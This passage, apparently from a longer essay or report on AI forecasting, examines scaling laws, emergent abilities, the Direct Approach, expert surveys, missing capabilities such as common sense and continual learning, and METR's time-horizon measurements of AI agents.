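Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much computation. The reducible loss (the part above E) falls by half, from about 0.25 to 0.12. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from 14% to 16%, and even a perfect predictor would reach only 18%. This small gain can still matter. A good model already handles spelling and grammar, so much of the remaining improvement has to come from harder things, such as getting facts right and following an argument.

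The history of this formula shows that experts can misread a real regularity. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly three, and that the large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier mistake to extrapolating from the early part of training runs.

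The new formula also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colored dots in one of the published graphs and found that the published constants fitted them badly. Rounding β to 0.28 had caused much of the problem. In addition, the software that searched for the best constants had stopped too early. The published margins of error were so narrow that about 600,000 training runs would have been necessary to justify them. With the corrected constants, the predicted losses are somewhat higher:

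| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times as much of both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Perfect predictor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The correction left the practical advice in place and made it more consistent. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the group's other results. The corrected constants imply about 20, the ratio the group used to train Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that α and β are nearly equal in practice, which keeps the best ratio almost the same at every compute budget.

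The value of E is less certain. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same kind of formula to results from a different collection of web text, and its constants give an E of about 1.87. Some difference is expected because some text is harder to predict. But this means that a loss only measures how well a model predicts a particular body of text, so the gap between 1.94 and 1.69 does not measure how far a model is from intelligence.

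In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) used Hoffmann's data to test how far the formula can be extrapolated. It described the results well when they fitted it to all the runs at once. When they fitted it only to runs that used less computation and left a fiftyfold gap, its predictions for the largest runs got noticeably worse. They then proposed a more elaborate formula that gave good predictions for up to a thousand times the computation, though only in experiments with models of up to two billion parameters. These results are encouraging for continued scaling because there seems to be a stable pattern to find, but they are also a reason not to trust any one formula far beyond its data.

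Data may run short before computation does. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Beyond a certain point, a larger model can't make up for a lack of text. Under the published constants, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.85, worse than the 1.81 of a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

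If data did keep up, progress would be fairly quick. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that each year better hardware multiplies the available computation by 1.5 and higher spending multiplies it by 2.5, while better algorithms make each operation about three times as effective. Together these multiply effective computation by about eleven a year, which the report rounds down to ten. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes two years, so the reducible loss would halve about every two years. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones sometimes break down.

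### From loss to performance on tasks

Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, provides some of the best early evidence that a lower loss brings better performance. Gopher was four times as large but trained on much less text, so the two used about the same computation. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.94. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. In 2021, forecasters expected the best model to score 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla appeared.

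The improvement was also broad. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On another collection of 62 varied tasks, it did worse on only four. A small drop in average loss came with gains in almost every subject and task, but no one could have used the formula to predict the exceptions.

Predicting a particular ability is much harder than predicting the loss. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, while the largest did so fairly often. Scores on such tasks stay near zero or chance over a long range of model sizes and then climb steeply. If abilities arrive this way, a smooth fall in loss is a poor guide to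 what the next model will be able to do.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the chance of getting one token right, raised to the tenth power:

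| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column could rise steadily from one model to the next while the right column stayed near zero and then rose sharply. When the Stanford group scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large benchmark appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a similarly strict rule.

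This finding does not show that emergent abilities are an illusion, though it is often taken to mean that. The strict score is often the one that matters to a user, since a bridge calculation with one wrong digit is wrong. Some jumps also remain under a gentler scoring rule. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with a smooth score. They also found that models of different sizes did about equally well on tasks if their losses were the same, which supports the link between loss and performance.

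A model that suddenly passes a milestone hasn't necessarily crossed a threshold of understanding, because the scoring rule can make gradual improvement look sudden. The rule can also give a score of zero to a model that has improved. In the table, a model that went from 50% to 70% accuracy per token would still fail almost every question, although it had made much of the progress needed to pass. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that the Stanford finding undermines claims of sudden leaps but fits well with steady progress from scale.

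### From tasks to general ability: the Direct Approach

Even if developers could predict every benchmark score from the loss, they would still need to know what loss corresponds to general ability. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to calculate this in 2023. They called their method the Direct Approach because it starts from the scaling law, whereas earlier estimates had often started from the computing power of the human brain.

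Their central idea is that if nobody can tell a model's work from a competent person's, then the model can do that work. The method has five steps:

1. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely people are to write any given text, and how likely the model is to produce it. The judge reads a text and adjusts the odds of human authorship after each token.
2. For text that a person wrote, the average evidence per token equals the model's reducible loss, provided that E really is the loss of a perfect predictor. A model with a lower reducible loss is therefore harder to detect.
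3. Calculate how many tokens the judge needs. To go from even odds to 90% confidence takes ln(9), or about 2.2 units of evidence, so the judge needs about 2.2 divided by the reducible loss.
4. Allow for the fact that human judges are less perceptive than the ideal one and need more text.
5. Choose a demanding kind of work, such as writing a scientific paper, and use the scaling law to find the computation at which the judge could no longer decide within the length of the paper.

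With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157, so the ideal judge would need about 14 tokens to identify a human author. For the model with ten times the parameters and data, the judge would need about 32. For the judge to need a whole paper of 5,000 tokens, a model's reducible loss would have to be 0.00044. According to the formula, reaching that loss would take about 10³⁸ operations, some 200 trillion times as many as Chinchilla used.

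That figure is for the ideal judge. If human judges needed fifty times as much text, a number chosen only for illustration, the required reducible loss would rise to 0.022 and the computation would fall to about 4 × 10²⁸ operations, less than a three-billionth of the ideal judge's figure. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, starting from Chinchilla in 2022, training runs would reach the ideal judge's figure around 2046 and the human judges' figure around 2030. The date therefore varies by about sixteen years depending on how observant human judges are, which is uncertain.

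The estimate is also sensitive to the constants. With those published in 2022, the computation needed to fool the human judges is almost a hundred times higher. The two estimates of E differ by 0.13, nearly six times the reducible loss that the model may have. A formula accurate enough to choose the size of next year's model may be far too inaccurate to estimate this computation.

But the weakest assumption is that a model that can fool a human judge can do the work. This is quite plausible for an ideal judge, who would notice if a model's papers contained false results more often than people's papers do. A human reader, however, may well accept a fluent paper about an experiment that nobody performed. So the allowance for human judges, which makes the computation feasible, also removes much of the reason to believe that the model can do science.

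Barnett and Besiroglu sensibly presented the result as something like an upper limit, since a system may be able to do a job without imitating how people write about it. The Direct Approach provides the explicit argument from a measured quantity to a general ability required by the objection from missing theory, and readers can see which assumptions to dispute. But it is far less precise than Fermi's measurement of k.

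### The bitter lesson

The historical argument for scaling comes from Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that seventy years of AI research show that the most effective methods are general ones that can use ever more computation, above all search and learning. Researchers tend to build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress eventually stalls. Then someone overtakes them with a simpler method and more computation.

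Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned which features to detect replaced programs that searched for edges and other features chosen by people. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' insights mattered less than they had hoped.

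Defenders of milestones usually lack this kind of track record. It shows which methods work best, so it supports a prediction that the first AGI, whenever it comes, will depend more on large-scale learning and search than on handwritten knowledge. It doesn't show how capable those methods can become, or that today's methods will lead to AGI.

Critics also dispute the history. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in an essay called *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the networks that succeeded in vision didn't have to learn that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture, because designers had built that idea into the networks' structure. He argued that human ingenuity was still needed, but had moved from writing features to designing networks. He also objected to the rising cost of the data and computation. Deep Blue is a mixed example too, since Sutton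 counts it as a victory for search although its scoring formula was largely handmade.

Sutton himself doubts that language models are the path to general intelligence. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they depend on what people have written, whereas an intelligent system should learn from the consequences of its own actions. He expected systems that learn this way to overtake language models. So one can accept the bitter lesson completely and still regard language models as another case of researchers relying on human knowledge.

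### What the AAAI survey asked

The most widely quoted evidence of expert doubt is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents, mostly researchers, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The result appeared in a report by a panel of 24 researchers.

Press accounts often changed the survey question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as a question about large language models. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up language models alone would not produce human-level AI. The actual wording covers all current approaches. Respondents who thought that scaling all of them would fail presumably thought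 the same of language models alone, so the press wasn't far wrong about what they believed. But the survey doesn't show that they thought language models were the problem.

The word "scaling" matters more. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more idea, and expects somebody to have it next year, should answer "unlikely", and so should one who thinks AGI is centuries away. The 76% is therefore the share of respondents who doubt that scaling is enough, whenever they expect AGI to arrive. They could still be completely confident that scaling trends will continue.

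According to The Decoder, 67% of the survey's respondents worked in academia and 53% were in North America. Academics have less commercial reason to promote scaling than company researchers, but also less access to the largest models. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% figure may be based on fewer than 475 people. Those who chose to answer questions about AGI may also hold unusually strong views about it.

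Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who served on the panel, gave New Scientist a reason, which the survey itself can't provide. According to TechSpot, he criticized companies for investing enormous sums in scaling without a comparable effort to understand what they were building. This is a version of the complaint that there is no theory, and the same reply applies: a method can succeed before anyone understands it.

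### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Hoffmann's formula covers only pre-training, but since late 2024 developers have made much of their progress by using reinforcement learning and letting the finished model reason for longer. Both sides of the dispute can cite this change as support.

Skeptics can point to ARC-AGI-1 as a test on which larger pre-training runs alone were not enough. Years of scaling pre-training barely raised the score, which rose substantially only with o3's longer reasoning.

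Supporters reply that the new methods also improve with computation. When o3 used about 172 times as much computation on the puzzles, its failure rate fell by nearly half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. A hundredfold increase in training computation cuts the reducible loss by a similar proportion. The two figures measure different things, so the similarity is probably a coincidence, but in both cases large increases in computation bring fairly dependable improvements.

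Whether o3 counts for or against scaling depends on what "scaling" means. If it means only larger pre-training runs, the leading developers have already stopped relying on it. If it means any general method that improves with computation, almost anything that works next will count as scaling, and the claim that scaling leads to AGI becomes very hard to refute. A useful version of the claim has to specify the methods in advance. The AAAI question didn't specify any, so respondents may have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning on reasoning was a "current approach" to scale up or a departure from one.

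Reinforcement learning weakens the argument that a shortage of text will stop progress. A model can generate its own attempts at a problem, and Genewein and colleagues think that training on such data may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly. The new limit is the supply of tasks with a reliable way to score the attempts. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests in seconds, but it can't easily evaluate whether a business strategy was wise.

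The change also makes the Direct Approach less relevant. Reinforcement learning rewards success rather than resemblance to human writing, so a model could become easy to distinguish from a person because it performs better. No formula like Hoffmann's links reinforcement learning to general ability. Developers can plot a success rate against computation, but the curve describes only the tasks they plotted, so they can't use it to predict whether practice in mathematics will help a model run a hospital.

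Predictions of an early plateau look much weaker after the results of 2026. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also mention the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. The Epoch Capabilities Index has also kept rising. These results support the view that scaling will continue to produce progress, provided that scaling includes the newer methods.

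The results are weaker evidence about whether scaling is sufficient, because a computer can check most of this work, and that is where reinforcement learning should succeed. Someone who thinks these methods will stall outside checkable subjects would have expected many of the same results, so they do little to distinguish that view from the optimists' view.

Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so Sarma and colleagues propose a better test: whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, reason about causes and sustain long chains of steps. If performance on such tasks stayed brittle despite a huge increase in computation, the case that scaling is not enough would be stronger.

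The ARC-AGI-3 games test part of this. Scores on them rose rapidly during 2026, which is better evidence for sufficiency than another mathematical result would be, because a skeptic who expected models to fail on unfamiliar problems would not have predicted it. The evidence is still limited because the games have closed-ended goals and there are doubts about Astra's training data.

Sarma and colleagues also describe skeptics with a stronger view, who think current systems can neither become AGI nor invent the methods that would produce it, because new paradigms require conceptual leaps that these systems can't reliably make. The claim about invention matters because, if scaled-up models can help researchers find the missing ideas, scaling leads to AGI in the causal sense even if no larger version of today's models would ever be AGI. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken the claim that such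 systems can't contribute anything new, but finding a proof for a problem that people have already stated is different from noticing that a whole approach to AI needs replacing.

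## Capabilities said to be missing, and what happened when some arrived

People who doubt that scaling is enough usually name an ability that humans have and AI systems lack, and argue that AGI can't arrive before that ability does. The argument rests on three claims: AGI needs the ability, current systems lack it, and current methods won't supply it soon. Lists such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues address the first two claims but contain little about the third.

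Skeptics who name an ability that AI lacks commit in advance to what would count as evidence against their view. A reply to the forum question *what achievements have people claimed will be warning signs* suggests treating lists of missing abilities as lists of warning signs. If someone says that current methods can't build good causal explanations, then a system that builds them should count as a warning sign. Some of these lists are now old enough to check.

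### The main candidates

Five abilities come up repeatedly:

- Learning continually after training means keeping new knowledge and skills from one job to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues and Ajeya Cotra both point to this gap.
- Learning from few examples means needing about as little practice as a person does. The Next Web (2021) quotes Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of deep learning, who wrote that background knowledge lets people learn to drive in just a few hours.
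- World models and planning mean predicting what will happen, including as a result of one's own actions, and choosing actions accordingly. LeCun is the best-known advocate of this view.
- Reliability means getting a task right nearly every time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if language models turned out to be an economic disappointment, this would be the reason, though he didn't expect it to happen.
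- Generalizing to new situations means coping with circumstances unlike those in training. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, quotes Chollet's complaint that AI systems can't make sense of situations that "deviate slightly from their training data".

Small differences in reliability matter over a long task because errors add up. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes has a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. Sutskever compared language models to his self-driving car, which seemed to do everything but still had a long way to go.

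LeCun's position is the most developed of the five. He argues that language models learn from text, which leaves out most of what a small child learns by watching and touching things. A system with a world model could predict the results of different sequences of actions and pick the sequence with the best predicted result. It would also plan at several levels, as a traveler first chooses a flight and later works out how to get to the airport. Predicting video pixel by pixel doesn't work well, because a scene can continue in countless ways that differ only in trivial details, such as how the leaves move, so LeCun wants systems to predict an abstract summary of the scene.

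In 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, it could plan how an arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. This is good evidence that the approach works for short physical tasks, but it leaves open whether language models can acquire the same understanding in another way.

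In 2022 LeCun said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves too, but that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023 language models were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object. LeCun can fairly reply that describing a table in words is different from predicting what a real table will do, but that means his example didn't test the ability he had in mind.

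### Whether two of the gaps are closing

The results of 2025 and 2026 show a good substitute for continual learning more than continual learning itself. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, but GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when its harness preserved its reasoning. This suggests that within a single game, a model's own notes can replace much of the learning a person would do. But Astra's parameters didn't change as it played, and each game is short. Neither result shows whether a system would be better at a job after a year than after a week, which is closer to what Cotra means by learning on the job.

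Whether AI still lags behind humans at learning from few examples depends on when one starts counting the examples. Once Astra could keep its reasoning, it finished a game it had not seen before in about half as many moves as the human baseline. By that measure, the gap has closed, at least for small games on a grid.

The gap is still enormous if one counts everything the system learned from beforehand. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over fifty years would get through about 2.2 billion words. Chinchilla was trained on roughly a trillion, nearly 500 times as many. An optimist can answer that people also start with what evolution built into their brains. Whether the difference matters depends on the definition of AGI. Needing so much experience counts against a system under Chollet's definition, but not under the one in OpenAI's charter, which is based only on the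 work a system can do.

### The Winograd schemas

Common sense is the best-documented case of a missing ability that seemed to arrive, and the test for it was the Winograd schema. The name comes from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader seems to need to know why a city council might turn down a demonstration.

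In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using such pairs to test AI. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules. The two sentences may differ by only a word or two, people must find both easy, and simple word associations must not give away the answer. This last rule excludes a sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so a program that always chooses the nearest noun, for instance, should score about 50%, because it will be right in one sentence and wrong in the other. People score around 95%.

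Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at about three examples an hour. The examples draw on varied knowledge. In one, a trophy won't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, and working out what "it" refers to requires knowing something about containers. Another requires knowing that people ought to be grateful to a friend who pays their college fees.

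Several researchers had doubts from the start. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the prize would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the challenge without any understanding. Ed Hovy, a specialist in language processing, predicted that a smart graduate student with enough resources would find a way. His prediction came true when Kocijan, still a graduate student, built the first system to do much better than chance.

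In the only formal competition, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. Scores were at roughly that level when an expert on a conference panel described by Yudkowsky felt "quite confident" that nobody would reach 80 or 90% within two years. In October 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that the forecast had about a year left. Kocijan's system reached 72.5% in May 2019. Another system scored 89% on a related set the following month, and by November a third had reached 90.1% on the standard set.

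The expert's forecast, which some people retell as a failed prediction, seems to have held, but only by a few months. Programs went from near chance to near human performance in about the time a student takes to earn a degree. The most useful lesson is that the expert was right about two years, yet this gave almost no information about the third.

### Whether common sense had arrived

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that machines had passed the test without acquiring common sense. Their admission is unusually credible because the group included Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped develop the challenge. They wrote that they had assumed a machine must resolve pronouns as people do, by using knowledge of the world. People who expected a champion chess program to think like a person had made the same mistake.

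Some of the sentences had shortcuts after all, which supports this conclusion. Paul Trichelair and others found in 2018 that word associations gave away the answer in 37 of the 273 standard sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. A program that got all 37 right and guessed on the rest would score about 57%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports almost exactly this score, 57.1%, for the system it counts as the first to beat chance on the original sentences.

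But these easy sentences can't explain a score of 90%. Yanai Elazar and others also proposed that the scoring was too lenient, that subtler clues remained in the sentences, and that models had picked up relevant knowledge and reasoning from their huge training sets. When the researchers corrected for these, performance fell significantly. The last explanation is an odd one to count against a model, since people also have to acquire their common sense. Many of the successful models had also trained on similar pronoun problems, and often couldn't give or even recognize the right explanation for a correct answer.

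The result could mean either that machines acquired common sense or that resolving these pronouns never required it. Kocijan and colleagues suggest a way to tell the difference, though they don't present it as a test. The same fact, that a large object won't fit into a small container, can be used to interpret a sentence, follow a video or load a truck. A system that can use it for all three can reasonably be said to know it, but if the system can use it only to resolve pronouns, then it was possible to pass the test without common sense.

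By that standard, the skeptical reading was probably right about the systems of 2019, but it is less convincing for later ones. Elazar's analysis covered only models that had trained on labelled examples of the task, as Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge. Today's general-purpose models don't need that training, and they can explain why the trophy doesn't fit, which one researcher wanted to require in 2013. Programs seem to have passed the test a few years before they gained some of the ability it was supposed to measure. In 2019 it was too early to conclude from the scores that common sense had arrived, though the shortcuts could make it seem further off than it was.

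Kocijan and colleagues now doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can test common sense adequately. They suggest giving systems longer tasks, such as reading a document and answering open-ended questions about it, or carrying out a new job from spoken or written instructions. Performance on these tasks is harder to score, which is why Levesque's multiple-choice format was so attractive.

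### Interviews about the limits of deep learning

The designers of a single test can choose badly, so a longer list of missing capabilities from a wider group is useful. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 and published the results in 2021. Most were computer scientists or machine learning researchers, but the group also included philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. She asked them what stood between deep learning and "high-level machine intelligence", which she defined as performing like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks.

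The experts named 40 limitations. Some overlap, and Cremer did not judge which were real. She was more interested in why experts disagreed, and traced much of the disagreement to five open questions:

- whether neural networks form abstract concepts
- how far they generalize
- whether they can build causal explanations
- whether planning emerges by itself in complex enough environments
- whether a system has to learn by acting on the world

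Optimists and pessimists often agreed that a limitation existed. Pessimists thought it showed that researchers still lacked an important insight. Optimists thought either that deep learning would overcome it or that intelligence didn't require the missing ability. Skeptics can similarly say that a test machines have passed was never necessary for intelligence, as in the skeptical reading of the Winograd result.

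Cremer finished the interviews shortly before OpenAI released GPT-3, so the limitations on the list can be checked against later models. One was an insufficient ability to construct and break down sentences according to grammatical rules, which nobody would list today. Others have held up much better, including the inability to keep learning after training. Some of the limitations were therefore not permanent, but they did not all disappear together as models became larger.

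### Mapping which abilities depend on which

A list gives every missing ability equal weight. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) tried to work out which ones matter most. Just as canaries warned coal miners of bad air, some abilities might give an early warning of fast progress because many others depend on them.

The method has three steps. First, experts name the milestones on the way to some event, such as high-level machine intelligence. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know, so machine learning researchers should describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists should say which human abilities they find missing in machines. Next, the experts draw a map with an arrow from A to B wherever they think progress on A would allow further progress on B. They argue about the arrows and vote if they can't agree. Finally,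 they look for canaries, which are either milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks that block the only route to something important.

To illustrate the method, the two researchers used Cremer's interviews for the milestones and drew the arrows themselves. A small part of their map looks like this:

| Milestone | What it would help to unlock | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Variable binding | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory | 4 |
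| Flexible memory | Continual learning, learning from changing data, revising old interpretations | 3 |
| Concept formation | Reasoning about things one can't observe | 1 |
| Reasoning about things one can't observe | Reasoning about causes | 1 |

Variable binding means keeping track of which thing fills which role, as a reader must do to tell "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". Variable binding and flexible memory have the most arrows, and both are among the three canaries that Cremer and Whittlestone propose. The third canary is reasoning about things one can't observe, such as another person's intentions. It has only one outgoing arrow in this part of the map, but it would be a bottleneck if it were the only way to reach causal reasoning.

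Cremer and Whittlestone's map comes closer to a linking theory than most claims about milestones, because it identifies which achievements should matter and gives reasons. But its arrows are themselves an untested theory. Cremer and Whittlestone call the map "far from definitive" and note that newly discovered connections could turn an ordinary milestone into a canary.

The years since 2021 show how hard it is to test such a map. Language models have mastered grammar and become very good at mathematics, and on the map both depend on variable binding. The models may have acquired variable binding, in which case the canary milestone has been reached, or grammar and mathematics may never have needed it, in which case the arrows were wrong. The Winograd schemas left the same ambiguity. If the models have acquired variable binding, flexible memory should also have become easier to achieve, yet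 GPT-5 still couldn't store new memories in 2025. That doesn't refute the map either, because an arrow means only that progress becomes possible, not that it will happen by a particular time.

Experts could make the arrows easier to test by stating whether A is strictly necessary for B and roughly how soon B should follow, but they have little to base this on. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest consulting people who study the order in which abilities develop in children and animals. Machines have not followed that order very closely. For example, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for recognizing a rotated shape.

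Cremer and Whittlestone reply that researchers already rely on such maps whenever they decide what to work on, and that one explicit map is better than many private ones. They would rather watch a few false canaries than miss a real one, and they want researchers to record the map's predictions and check them. This is a reasonable argument for using the map to decide what to monitor, but it gives much less support to a claim that AGI is five years away because AI has reached a particular milestone.

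### A missing piece and a distant goal

As Yudkowsky argued, a missing ability doesn't show that AGI is far off unless we know how long that ability will take to develop. Scores on the Winograd sentences rose from 58% to 90% in about three years, after decades in which such sentences had seemed far too hard for computers.

A long list of missing abilities makes AGI look especially remote only if the gaps are independent. Suppose AGI needs five missing abilities, and each has a 50% chance of arriving within five years. The chance that all five arrive in time is about 3% if they are independent, but 50% if a single idea would supply them all. A skeptic therefore needs to know how the gaps are related as well as how many there are, and the arrows on a map like Cremer and Whittlestone's are guesses about those relationships.

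The opposite mistake is to conclude that AGI must be near because one can't see any obstacle. Failing to see an obstacle is good evidence that none exists only if one would probably have noticed one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious obstacle exists, looks for one and finds nothing. If they would overlook such an obstacle 80% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. If they would overlook it 10% of the time, it falls to 9%. The history of AI doesn't suggest that researchers are good at noticing obstacles. Minsky evidently didn't see how hard it would be to build a robot that could grease a car.

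*Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* points out that many deep learning researchers spent years hearing that neural networks couldn't do certain things, and then proved the skeptics wrong. As a result, they tend to be too dismissive of other claims about limits, such as the claim that nobody can accurately predict crime or a person's job performance. Their past success is weak evidence against that kind of limit, because a better network can't overcome it if the data don't contain the answer.

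Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has criticized the "no obstacle" inference at length. In one online exchange, a reader said it wasn't clear why a clever way of training a model continuously, with little new theory, wouldn't be enough. Benson-Tilsen answered that minds have an extraordinary amount of structure, so it would be strange to get one by default. He asked how long it would take biologists to make a self-replicating organism from scratch, without copying any DNA from existing ones.

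The reader objected that AI developers don't start from scratch, because they have training data that people produced by thinking. Benson-Tilsen replied that these data are a poor guide to how thinking works. He compared the problem to working out a metal-casting machine's design by watching commodity prices. The analogy is good for text that records only conclusions, but weaker for text that shows its working, such as a mathematical proof. The reader also pointed out that learning systems have repeatedly produced more structure than their designers understood. Benson-Tilsen accepted this for evolution but questioned how much structure programs like AlphaZero had acquired.

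He doesn't claim to know what is missing. He sees many ideas in how evolution, children and scientists learn that AI researchers haven't tried, but admits he can't picture even these adding up to a general intelligence. He also doesn't treat the amount of data that models need as proof that AGI is far away. He thinks anyone who gives AGI even odds of arriving by about 2029, or a chance below 0.05%, is overconfident unless they know something decisive that he doesn't.

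## From longer coding tasks to automated AI research

A forecaster who can't say what current AI systems lack may still expect AI to discover it. On this view, AI will complete longer and longer software tasks until it can do most of the work of AI research, and that research will produce AGI. Today's systems would be tools for building AGI, whether or not they resemble it. Unlike most claims about milestones, this one includes a causal mechanism, so each step can be examined.

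### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the evidence for the first step comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Its researchers collect tasks that a computer can score, mostly in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning. Skilled people do many of the tasks against the clock, and METR estimates a time for the rest. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

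P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function Epoch AI uses for its index. When t equals h, the system succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon.

A horizon of 16 hours refers to the time a person would take, and the AI system often finishes much sooner. The people METR times are usually new to the project. On a small set of real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio is typical, an experienced colleague might finish a 16-hour task in one to three hours.

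GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. GPT-5 reached about three and a half hours in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, which is about eight doublings from GPT-4 in three years. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the doubling time at four months for 2024 through 2025, and at three months for 2025. METR extrapolated its original trend to predict that, in under five years, AI agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

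The most recent measurements are the least certain. The margin of error for Mythos runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours, a range equal to nearly eleven months of progress if horizons double every four months. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a horizon of 12 hours is close to the most that METR's tasks can measure, because longer tasks are expensive to build and validate. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable. If a system can do nearly every task in the collection, it is hard to tell from the results whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

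The required success rate also matters a great deal. These figures come from Metavert's table:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Opus 4.6's time horizon is almost twice Gemini's at a 50% success rate, but slightly shorter at 80%. The margins of error overlap, so this may be chance. Still, someone who wants to delegate work without checking it should probably care more about the 80% horizon, or about an even higher success rate that METR's tasks can't measure well.

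### Extending the trend to a month or a year

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. The number of doublings from a 16-hour horizon to a longer one is log₂(target / 16), and multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait:

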